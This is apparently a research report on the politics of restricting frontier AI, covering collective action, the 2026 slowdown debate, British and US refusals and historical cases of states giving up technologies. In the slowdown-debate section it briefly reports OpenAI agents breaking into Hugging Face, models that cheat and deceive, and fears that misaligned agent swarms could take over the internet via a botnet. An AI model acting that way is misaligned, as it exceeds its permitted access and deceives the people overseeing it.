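The AI industry has put large sums into politics, though not all on the same side. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The donations alone are not evidence that anyone's vote changed. A legislator who takes industry money and opposes a pause may have opposed it already, and the industry may have donated for that reason.

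### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of voters

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot to lose can defeat a much larger group that has more to gain in total. Suppose a ban would cost five companies $10 billion each and be worth $1,000 to each of 200 million citizens. The citizens would gain $200 billion in total, four times what the companies would lose. But a lobbying campaign that raises the chance of defeating the ban by one percentage point is worth $100 million to each company. One more letter to a senator barely changes the odds, and each citizen gets the ban's protection whether or not they write, so most don't write.

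The problem remains even if citizens believe their lives depend on the ban, because that belief doesn't make a single letter more likely to matter. Campaign groups can partly solve it by doing the work on everyone's behalf. ControlAI, for example, wrote the British bill and published the letter that more than 70 MPs and peers signed.

Local fights over data centres reverse the usual pattern because the noise and higher bills fall on neighbours who can attend the same council meeting, and a few hundred votes may decide the outcome. This helps explain why opponents of AI have won so many local votes and so few national ones.

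In September 2026, the heads of three of the largest AI companies asked for slower AI development, and the US government refused. By Olson's reasoning, AI companies should instead be the main opponents of a slowdown.

### The September slowdown debate

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. The second is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

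Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares research on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can cheat and deceive, so he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

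1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and training. Anthropic has committed to this by itself and wants governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

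Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training, and warns that parts of the second step are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is the obvious obstacle, since companies that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

Murphy (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk backed the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI development (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). All three also called for stronger safeguards and government-backed oversight, according to an AFP story in Gulf News, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.

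Their support fits Olson's theory better if the companies care most about their position relative to one another. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but it loses much less if they all slow down together. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. A more cynical explanation is that shared limits could protect the leading companies from newcomers. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules to suit itself.

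House Speaker Mike Johnson and Donald Trump both refused the next day. Johnson told CNN that Congress should not impose an emergency moratorium "because China will overlap us". Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins".

Johnson rejected something Amodei had not proposed. His answer applies better to Sanders's bill. It also leaves room for some kind of pacing, since he wanted to bring the companies' leaders together, perhaps at the White House, to "sort this out". Trump's answer leaves less room, because any slowdown could shrink the lead he wants to protect.

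Governments that refuse to restrict AI on their own have serious reasons. The United States can slow down later if the danger becomes clearer, but it may never regain a lost lead. If AI decides future wars, or even just future cyberattacks, a country that falls behind leaves its citizens and allies vulnerable to a rival. There is no agreed way to check whether China has slowed down too. Stopping would also impose an immediate cost on an industry that supports a lot of American investment, while the size of the risk it would remove is uncertain. Someone could therefore take the risk of losing control of AI seriously and still refuse to restrict it first.

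This case is weakest in assuming that the government can safely wait. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is roughly right, a government that waits for clearer evidence may get it from the disaster itself. How much a lone pause would help China depends on the size of the American lead and on how much of China's progress comes from copying.

### How many people can block a law

Political scientists use the term "veto player" for anyone who must agree before a policy can change. George Tsebelis, who developed the idea in *Veto Players* (2002), argued that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their views diverge.

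An American ban could be blocked at several points. The Speaker can normally keep a bill from reaching a vote in the House. Most bills in the Senate need the votes of 60 of its 100 members to end debate, so the majority that Sanders's side will hold from January is not enough. The president can veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. As long as Trump opposes a ban, its supporters would need many Republican votes.

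Veto players limit new laws more than they limit a president who acts informally. If VandeHei's report of blocked models is right, Trump's officials can restrict individual models without asking Congress. They can introduce such restrictions quickly and drop them just as quickly. A statutory ban would be hard to repeal for the same reasons that it is hard to pass.

Britain has far fewer veto players than the United States. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law it wants, and the House of Lords can usually only delay it by about a year. This should make a ban much easier to pass than in the United States, but only if the government wants one, because it can also stop nearly any bill it dislikes. Sobel's bill mainly needed the support of Andy Burnham's government, which refused.

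### Why the British government said no

Ministers gave their fullest reasons when they rejected a related proposal. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres, which he called a "vital safety net" against a runaway system. The Cabinet Office answered that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models at home would not stop others from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), quoting the BBC, reports that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo similarly said switching off access would do little to protect Britons from superintelligences built in the United States.

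That argument is strong when applied to a country with little frontier development of its own. It answers Clement-Jones less convincingly, because a switch could still contain a malfunctioning system inside a British hospital or power network, even if copies kept running abroad.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then gave another reason for not passing a ban. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he told the Labour Party conference Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already. He said the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

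John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a prohibition. A developer can also train abroad. The picture agency Getty Images dropped the training claim from its lawsuit against Stability AI because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain.

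Narayan's claim would weaken the objection that a ban is expensive. If nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, banning it would cost the country almost nothing. The ban would also do almost nothing to reduce the danger, so it would mainly be useful as a diplomatic signal, which is partly why Sobel's supporters want it.

Ministers say they prefer targeted rules. Under the official policy, set out in a minister's reply to a written question from one of the letter's signatories, existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Goldsmith and Wood, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This approach can deal with a biased hiring tool, but it gives nobody control over a model that a laboratory is still training. In PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026), the minister calls for a middle ground between "boomerism"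 and "doomerism". However, he had not ruled out going further, telling the chair of a Commons committee in a letter of 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

The economic case for caution about restricting AI depends more on using AI than on building it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity. The committee calculates that the top of that range would bring a gain of £38 billion a year and make the economy £400 billion larger after ten years. By the same calculation, the bottom would bring about £12 billion a year and £120 billion after ten years. Even the lower figure is substantial, and Britain could lose some of the gain if strict rules led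 foreign companies to withhold their models. The risk is greater with a broad power to halt models than with a narrow ban on superintelligence, which would leave ordinary AI services on sale.

Britain also has security reasons to avoid restrictions. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) promised to strengthen the government's cyber defences using frontier AI and to set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. Britain can't strengthen its defences this way without access to the best models, while its attackers can use any model they like. It also relies on the AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists, to test new models for danger. Companies allow this testing voluntarily, so a government that antagonises them might learn less about the next dangerous model.

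Critics think ministers have waited too long. In a Lords debate on 4 June, one speaker listed "too soon to legislate" among the government's excuses and complained that AI was already rejecting young job applicants without their knowledge (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights says the government has concentrated on AI's benefits for growth, but credits ministers with important steps on national security.

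### The Commons committee and the power to stop

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It put their evidence straight to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

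The report followed on 18 November. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's rules and recommended ways to close each one. The government has no legal right to examine models before release and no power to restrict or halt their deployment, and companies have no duty to report incidents. The AI Security Institute cannot fill these gaps, because it is not a regulator and depends on the companies' cooperation.

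Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party, so its findings are harder to dismiss than a complaint from the opposition. The committee also wants growth, as the government does. It argues that safety rules would speed up the adoption of AI, because people and businesses will not adopt AI they don't trust.

The committee wants the government to be able to stop a particular model when the evidence of danger is strong enough. A worried minister could accept this much more easily than a ban on superintelligence, which the committee did not request. The committee also concedes the government's main point, that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Britain could use a halting power to keep such a model off its own market, but not to make the developer stop training it.

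### When a crisis opens a window

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that major changes tend to happen in short "windows". A window opens when a problem has people's attention, someone has a solution ready, and politicians have a reason to act. It closes when attention moves elsewhere.

In the United States, the summer's break-ins were the problem, and the Sanders–Casar bill was one proposed solution. But a halt lacked political support because the Republicans who controlled Congress and the White House did not want one.

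In Britain, restrictions became more politically feasible in November. The AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that, on the present course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it called this highly uncertain. A cyberattack also hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. According to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. On 30 November, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham told senior MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined. He added that people in the AI laboratories were themselves saying that intervention was needed.

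Britain's prime minister warned of "a dangerous tipping point" two months after his AI minister complained of doomerism. He created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for international agreement on four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and the use of AI for good. He hopes to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency next year.

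At home, he promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. He did not announce a ban or a power to halt models. The bill was already before Parliament, and it suited the crisis because better defences are the natural response to a cyberattack. Kingdon's account helps explain the choice, because governments in a hurry tend to use the solution they already have. Campaigners for a ban may have to wait for an incident in Britain where a system clearly escapes its developer's control and better cyber defences would not have helped.

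Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the committee behind the November report, pressed Burnham on whether the companies would cooperate. He said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If he is right, even the company that promised to give evaluators access limits what the public can learn from them.

### Four political systems compared

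The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China differ on each of the conditions that might explain their choices.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic AI industry | Most of the leading developers | Google DeepMind's head office, under an American parent | Mistral, but few rivals to the leaders | Several developers close behind the Americans |
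| Public concern | High; 64% say AI is developing too fast | Ipsos finds Europeans relatively nervous | Ipsos finds Europeans relatively nervous | Ipsos finds people in Asia relatively excited |
| Who can block a law | The House, the Senate and the president | In practice, the government | The Commission, the Parliament and a large enough minority of member states | The Communist Party leadership |
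| Perceived rivalry | Fear that China will overtake | Fear of losing growth and access to foreign models | Fear of falling further behind both leaders | Competition with the United States |
| Main restrictions so far | Local limits on data centres; reported pressure on individual models | Rules on particular uses; voluntary testing of models | Banned uses, and safety duties for the largest models | Political tests before public release |

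More actors can block a law in the EU than in Britain. Only the Commission can normally propose a law, a majority of the Parliament has to support it, and four member states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can usually block it. Yet the EU has passed the stricter law. Its market is much larger, so a foreign developer has more to lose by staying away. The Commission also proposed the AI Act early, in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before most governments saw AI as a race. A similar proposal would probably be harder to pass today, now that member states have pushed to delay parts of the Act.

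China and the United States both have large AI industries and regard each other as rivals, but China restricts the public release of chatbots far more. The Communist Party leadership wants those restrictions, and nobody else can block them. They also do little to set China back in its competition with the United States, because they don't cover unreleased models.

None of the four has a law that stops companies from training more powerful models. Perceived rivalry discourages this kind of restriction more than any other, and governments have avoided it whether their public was anxious or excited about AI, and whether they had one veto player or many.

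### Which conditions seem necessary

No country has banned superintelligence or paused frontier AI on its own, so there is no successful case to test possible conditions against. But the refusals and the milder restrictions already in force suggest that two conditions are close to necessary.

A ban needs at least the consent of whoever controls the executive. In Britain and China, the leadership can stop almost any law. The US Congress could in theory override a presidential veto, but only with far more support from both parties than any AI bill has had so far.

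Leaders also have to believe that a restriction will do some good even if their rivals carry on. Italy's privacy orders and Ireland's limits on data centres clearly met this condition, because they protected people at home whatever other countries did. By contrast, when Burnham became far more worried in November about losing control of AI, he still sought an international agreement because he did not think Britain could remove the danger by itself.

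Other conditions make governments more likely to accept restrictions but are not essential. China imposed political tests on chatbots without public pressure, and the EU began work on its law without an AI disaster. A country with a small AI industry has less to lose from a restriction, but a ban it adopts alone can also remove less danger. Support from AI companies helps less than one might expect, since Trump and Johnson turned down a slowdown that three of the industry's most powerful executives wanted.

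## When have states given up other technologies on their own?

States that gave up a technology on their own usually had a substitute for it. Five cases since the 1960s fit this pattern: American biological weapons, a planned Swedish atomic bomb, CFCs in American spray cans, genetically modified crops in the European Union, and German nuclear power. Four of the five decisions still stand, although German leaders now regret theirs. Unlike frontier AI, none of these technologies was both highly profitable and central to a contest with a close rival.

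### American biological weapons and the Soviet expansion

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme and limit itself to defensive research, such as work on immunisation. He kept the country's chemical weapons but promised not to use lethal or incapacitating ones first. The United States destroyed its biological weapons in 1971 and 1972.

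Nixon said biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". His government also had more selfish reasons to give them up. It already had nuclear weapons, and biological weapons would mostly help poorer countries that could not afford a nuclear arsenal. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) quotes British analysts of the period, who saw a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb".

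Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union resisted until 1971. It and the United States then removed the British draft's ban on research and its on-site inspections, and they signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

By then the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, the opposite of what the treaty required. The arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the decision to the end of 1971. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, some of which could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated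 such programme ever.

The American decision probably did not cause this expansion, since the Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one. American deception could also have provoked the expansion. After November 1969, American agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a covert programme was continuing, and they ended the deception only in mid-1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to expand. It does not appear in Central Committee documents either, but the ones he cites date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a choice made in 1971.

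American research helped the Soviets. According to Leitenberg, nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme, and the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its weapons. Stopping the American work could not undo what the Soviets had already learned from it.

Western governments got an inside account of the programme only when the director of a major Soviet facility defected to Britain in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close it, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and promised to abolish it, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

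The United States nevertheless kept to its decision, and the Soviet cheating did it little harm. It could still use nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet systems for delivering biological weapons could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska. They could reach Western Europe and China, so much of the remaining danger fell on other countries. Soviet citizens were also in danger. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

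### The Swedish bomb

Sweden, a neutral country close to the Soviet Union, began studying nuclear weapons soon after Hiroshima. In 1954 its supreme commander publicly argued for a Swedish bomb. The governing Social Democrats were divided, so the government postponed the decision. It officially allowed research only into protection against nuclear attack, but interpreted "protection" loosely enough to keep the option of a bomb open. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and wound down the remaining work over the next few years.

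A nuclear bomb would have taken money from the rest of Sweden's armed forces and might have made the country a target. Many Swedes also objected to it on moral grounds. Instead of building one, Sweden relied on large conventional forces and the hope of American help. A 1960 American policy paper envisaged helping Sweden against a Soviet attack, but Sweden had no formal guarantee, and historians disagree about how much its leaders counted on American help.

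The Soviet Union went on to build thousands more warheads, but Sweden did not restart its programme. It joined NATO in March 2024, which gave it a formal promise of protection.

Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly observe that smaller countries can accept limits on weapons because major powers offer them more security than they could build for themselves. Such a country loses little by stopping alone. Stopping alone would be riskier for the United States, because no stronger ally could protect it if it fell behind.

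The Swedish government also stopped without having to win a decisive argument against building the bomb. It postponed the decision, which gave the bomb's supporters less to fight against, and the case for building it weakened in the meantime. A temporary pause on AI might work in a similar way, but unlike the Swedish bomb, AI has companies waiting to sell it.

### CFCs in American spray cans

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. DuPont, the largest producer, warned that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

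Companies began to abandon CFC sprays before the federal government banned them. The consumer products company Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs as propellants, and other large companies followed (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). Oregon banned them in aerosols. Federal agencies ordered a national phase-out in March 1978, and from 15 October manufacturers could no longer make CFCs for most sprays. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) lists exemptions for uses that officials considered essential, including some inhaled medicines and aircraft maintenance products, and notes that many producers had already switched to other gases or mechanical pumps.

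According to an EPA rule in the Federal Register (1993), the ban cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by about 95 per cent, which eliminated nearly half of all American CFC consumption. That probably overstates the ban's effect. Emissions from sprays had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. If the 95 per cent is measured from 1973, more than two-fifths of the fall came before the ban, though the threat of regulation may have led companies to cut back sooner.

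European governments rejected the American approach, and producers such as Britain's ICI kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market because of the ban. The fall in demand at home would by itself have reduced their share, since CFCs were expensive to transport relative to their price and companies made them near their customers. European producers therefore did not necessarily take over all those sales.

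The ban on CFC sprays lasted, but by the mid-1980s growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the earlier decline. The EPA had proposed extending controls to these other uses in 1980 but did not succeed. CFCs were just as harmful to ozone whether they came from a spray can or a refrigerator. The main difference was that sprays had cheap alternatives, while DuPont had found the replacements for other uses too toxic or too costly. Companies later expected to sell such replacements for five to ten times the price of ordinary CFCs.

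This is perhaps the best evidence in any of the five cases that having a substitute matters, because the same country treated the same chemical differently depending on whether it had one. But other things changed too, as scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss in the early 1980s and the Reagan administration disliked regulation. DuPont began supporting international limits in 1986, after the discovery of the ozone hole, partly because it expected to profit from the new chemicals. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol the following year.

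### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

The EU approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. People worried about the crops' effects on health and the environment, and mad cow disease had recently damaged trust in food regulators. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing these products. The European Commission did not force approvals through.

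This halt happened without a vote in any legislature. Companies needed official permission to sell a new crop, so governments could stop them by withholding it. People who can block a decision usually protect the status quo, which here meant that nobody could sell a new product. A US licensing system for frontier AI, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, would give opponents of AI the same advantage.

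Europeans gave up less under the halt than they would have under a complete ban. Farmers kept planting conventional seed, and Europe went on importing modified soya that it had approved before the halt, mainly to feed livestock. Meanwhile, the area planted with modified crops worldwide grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004, mostly in the Americas.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 about the EU's halt on approving genetically modified crops. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused "undue delay", but the EU had already resumed approvals after adopting its labelling rules. The halt therefore ended roughly when its stated condition was met, as a sincere moratorium should. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban growing the crops on their own territory, and more than half have done so. EU negotiators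 agreed in December 2025 to loosen the rules for many gene-edited plants.

### German nuclear power

Germany got a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power until March 2011. A 2002 law had already set out a gradual exit, but Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010. A few months later, the accident at Fukushima in Japan turned opinion against nuclear power. According to BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste, an ethics commission concluded that the country could give up nuclear power within a decade. Parliament cancelled the extension, and eight reactors lost their permission to operate that August.

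The other nine closed in stages. After Russia invaded Ukraine, parliament kept the last three running for a few extra months, until 15 April 2023, as BASE recounts.

After the first closures in Germany's nuclear phase-out, coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha found this in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* by comparing power generation after the closures with an estimate of what would have happened without them. They estimate that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from fossil fuels raised the risk of death. They conclude that the benefits exceed this cost only if one greatly overestimates the danger or cost of a nuclear accident.

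A government that restricts AI could make a similar mistake if it ignored what people would use instead. If hospitals gave up an accurate AI system, for example, patients would still face whatever errors their doctors make without it.

France kept its reactors, but Spain planned to follow Germany and close its own. Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) quotes a Spanish clean-energy representative who said in 2024, "We are following them." Conservative parties that support nuclear power won Spain's election in late November 2026, though energy was not the main issue.

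German leaders have changed their minds too. The energy minister, Katherina Reiche, called the nuclear phase-out a "huge mistake" (World Nuclear News' *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'*). Chancellor Friedrich Merz agrees that it was a strategic mistake but calls it "irreversible" (Environment Africa's *Germany's phase-out of nuclear energy irreversible, says Merz* (2026)). But a group of former plant managers and nuclear experts told the government in a June letter that a restart was technically feasible (World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026)).

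The exit now remains in place largely because the plants are being dismantled. A ban on training AI would have much less of this protection. If a later government repealed it, companies could resume work as soon as they had enough chips and staff, and they would still have the weights of their earlier models.

### Is restraint more common than people remember?

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often states hold back from promising technologies, because they remember the weapons that countries built and the treaties that failed more than the plans that were never carried out. One such plan was Edward Teller's for a bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Maas also lists nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet computer network called OGAS, and radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union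 abandoned even though an attempt at a treaty had failed.

The most useful count of states giving up a technology is for nuclear weapons. Maas cites estimates that states undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Ten countries have built their own nuclear weapons, which implies that about seven in ten programmes ended without a bomb. South Africa, one of the ten, later dismantled its weapons.

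Emery-Xu and colleagues are more pessimistic about the cases that matter most for AI. They find no clear example of a major power holding back from a powerful military technology when it had no ready substitute. They consider three treaties that look like exceptions:

- The Biological Weapons Convention restricted weapons that were hard to use safely and inferior to nuclear ones.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons in space, but the superpowers had largely lost interest in doing so. It limited deployment, which other countries could easily observe, and left development alone.
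- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that did not yet work well enough to change the strategic balance. The United States withdrew once they began to look viable.

These two arguments are compatible, because restraint can be common overall but rare among major powers with a great deal at stake. Most of the countries that gave up nuclear programmes were small or medium-sized, like Sweden, and many had a powerful ally. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council all built nuclear weapons and kept them.

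Only one of the five cases, the American biological weapons programme, directly tests the claim about substitutes. Sweden was not a major power, and the spray gases, crops and power stations were not weapons. The United States was a major power and had nuclear weapons as a substitute, so its case supports the claim. But the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and expanded its biological programme anyway, so a substitute may make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

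"No clear example" is also weaker evidence than it may seem. There have been few major powers and few weapons that could transform the balance between them, so there were few chances for an exception. Emery-Xu and colleagues support their claim with a list of arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century, but a state that stopped alone would not appear on such a list because it would have signed no treaty.

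Maas's unilateral cases don't clearly refute the claim either. A country that already had hydrogen bombs had little need for a 10-gigaton one, and missiles and ordinary bombers could fill the role planned for nuclear-powered aircraft.

### How the choice of cases can mislead

All five cases ended in restraint, so they cannot show on their own how often states stop under similar conditions. It helps to compare these states with rivals that continued. European spray makers could have used the same alternative propellants as American ones, but their governments rejected a ban. American farmers planted modified crops even though they also had conventional seed. Both sides had a substitute in each case, so having one cannot explain why only one side stopped. Public pressure probably explains more of the difference, since American consumers turned against CFC sprays early and European consumers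 distrusted modified food.

Hindsight can also make an abandoned weapon look as if it was never much use. Maas warns that people may then mistake deliberate restraint for a simple technical judgement. If weapons count as weak or replaceable merely because states abandoned them, no case could contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues. The safest evidence is what officials thought at the time. The British assessment of biological weapons is evidence of this kind, but the scale of the Soviet programme suggests that its leaders judged the weapons' value differently.

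Secrecy can make restraint look more common than it is. Before defectors exposed the Soviet programme, a historian might reasonably have listed the Soviet Union among the countries that had renounced biological weapons. Some states that now appear to have given up a technology may likewise be pursuing it in secret.

### How closely the cases resemble AI

The table compares the five technologies with frontier AI, as they stood when each state made its decision.

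| Technology | Commercial value | Ease of copying | Visibility to outsiders | Close rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American biological weapons | Almost none | Fairly easy for a state with skilled biologists | Low | The Soviet Union, which continued in secret |
| Swedish nuclear weapons | Little, apart from links to civilian reactors | Hard, because of the materials needed | Moderate | The Soviet Union, far ahead |
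| CFCs in American sprays | High | Easy for a chemical company | High | European producers, in trade only |
| Modified crops in the EU | High | Easy, since many seeds reproduce | High | Farmers in the Americas, in trade only |
| German nuclear power | High | Hard | Very high | None |
| Frontier AI | Very high | Easy for a finished model, hard for large-scale training | High for data centres, low for research | China, probably months behind the United States |

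Biological weapons are the closest match to AI in rivalry and secrecy. The Soviet Union hid dozens of facilities for nearly two decades, and a state could hide AI research similarly, though large training runs should be harder to conceal. But unlike AI, biological weapons had no consumer market, so Nixon could end the US programme without harming a large industry or taking a popular product away from voters.

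The commercial cases are more like AI in that respect, and they offer some encouragement. The ban on CFCs survived even though American companies lost money. But if European companies gained anything from the ban, it was only sales. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive military advantage will need much stronger reasons to stop.

States found it hard to give up technologies that were easy to copy, even without a military rival. Brazil's courts blocked the commercial planting of modified soya in 1998, but farmers smuggled in seed from Argentina and grew so much that the government legalised their harvest in 2003. AI weights are even easier to smuggle. Emery-Xu and colleagues see chips as the main exception, because so few companies can supply them.

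They are less hopeful about inspections. They note that counting stored explosives doesn't make them less powerful, but that cyber weapons lose most of their value once a rival knows what they are. A state might therefore refuse to let inspectors examine its most capable AI, even if it didn't mind revealing the system's size. They go too far in saying that South Africa developed nuclear weapons entirely undetected, because a Soviet satellite spotted the country's test site in 1977. The programme was small and secret, but it still needed some large, visible facilities.

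Maas identifies several features that helped states give up a technology on their own in the past. The technology took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way, one institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. AI lacks most of these features. Companies can sell each new model while developing the next, and several companies compete at the frontier. Public dislike is the exception, at least in the United States, where most adults think AI is developing too fast.

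Whether superintelligence has a substitute depends on what a government expects from it. ControlAI's supporters would keep today's AI models and give up only a system that nobody could control. For them, a ban resembles Nixon's decision to renounce an uncontrollable weapon while keeping a more dependable one. A leader who believes that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" sees no substitute. There is no clear case of a major power giving up a weapon that it viewed this way.

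## What happens when some states restrict AI and others permit it?

When a state restricts AI, some of the restricted activity moves to states that permit it. Data centres have moved fairly easily, and openly published models spread regardless of national rules. The leading AI companies would find it much harder to leave the United States. In Europe, companies have delayed or withheld some products, mostly because of data protection law. Strict governments also come under pressure to loosen their rules, though the differences between states give everyone a chance to see which rules work.

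### Why states end up with different rules

Governments face different harms, have different industries to protect, and pass laws at different speeds. Singapore, for example, was short of land and electricity for data centres, while the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor had room for them and wanted the investment.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can step up enforcement or tolerate the evasion. A company that finds the rules too burdensome can leave the market, as Google did in China. The scholars expect countries to keep separate rules where they care most about independence, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate only where the benefits are clear.

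States that share a law can enforce it differently. Lancieri and colleagues accuse technology companies of capturing Ireland's privacy regulator to prevent enforcement of the GDPR, the same law that Italy's regulator used to suspend ChatGPT.

### How leakage can cancel a restriction

Leakage is the share of restricted activity that reappears in a state that permits it. The term comes from climate policy, where leakage occurs when, for example, a factory moves from a country that taxes carbon emissions to one that doesn't.

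Suppose a state stops 100 units of AI training and 60 units reappear abroad, so leakage is 60 per cent. If training is equally dangerous everywhere, global risk falls by 40 units. If each foreign unit is twice as dangerous as a domestic one, the 60 units carry as much risk as 120 domestic ones, and global risk rises by 20. Global risk doesn't change if a foreign unit is 100/60, or about 1.67, times as dangerous.

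The break-even point is 1 divided by the leakage rate:

| Leakage | Global risk falls only if a foreign unit is less dangerous than this many domestic units |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 |
| 40% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 |

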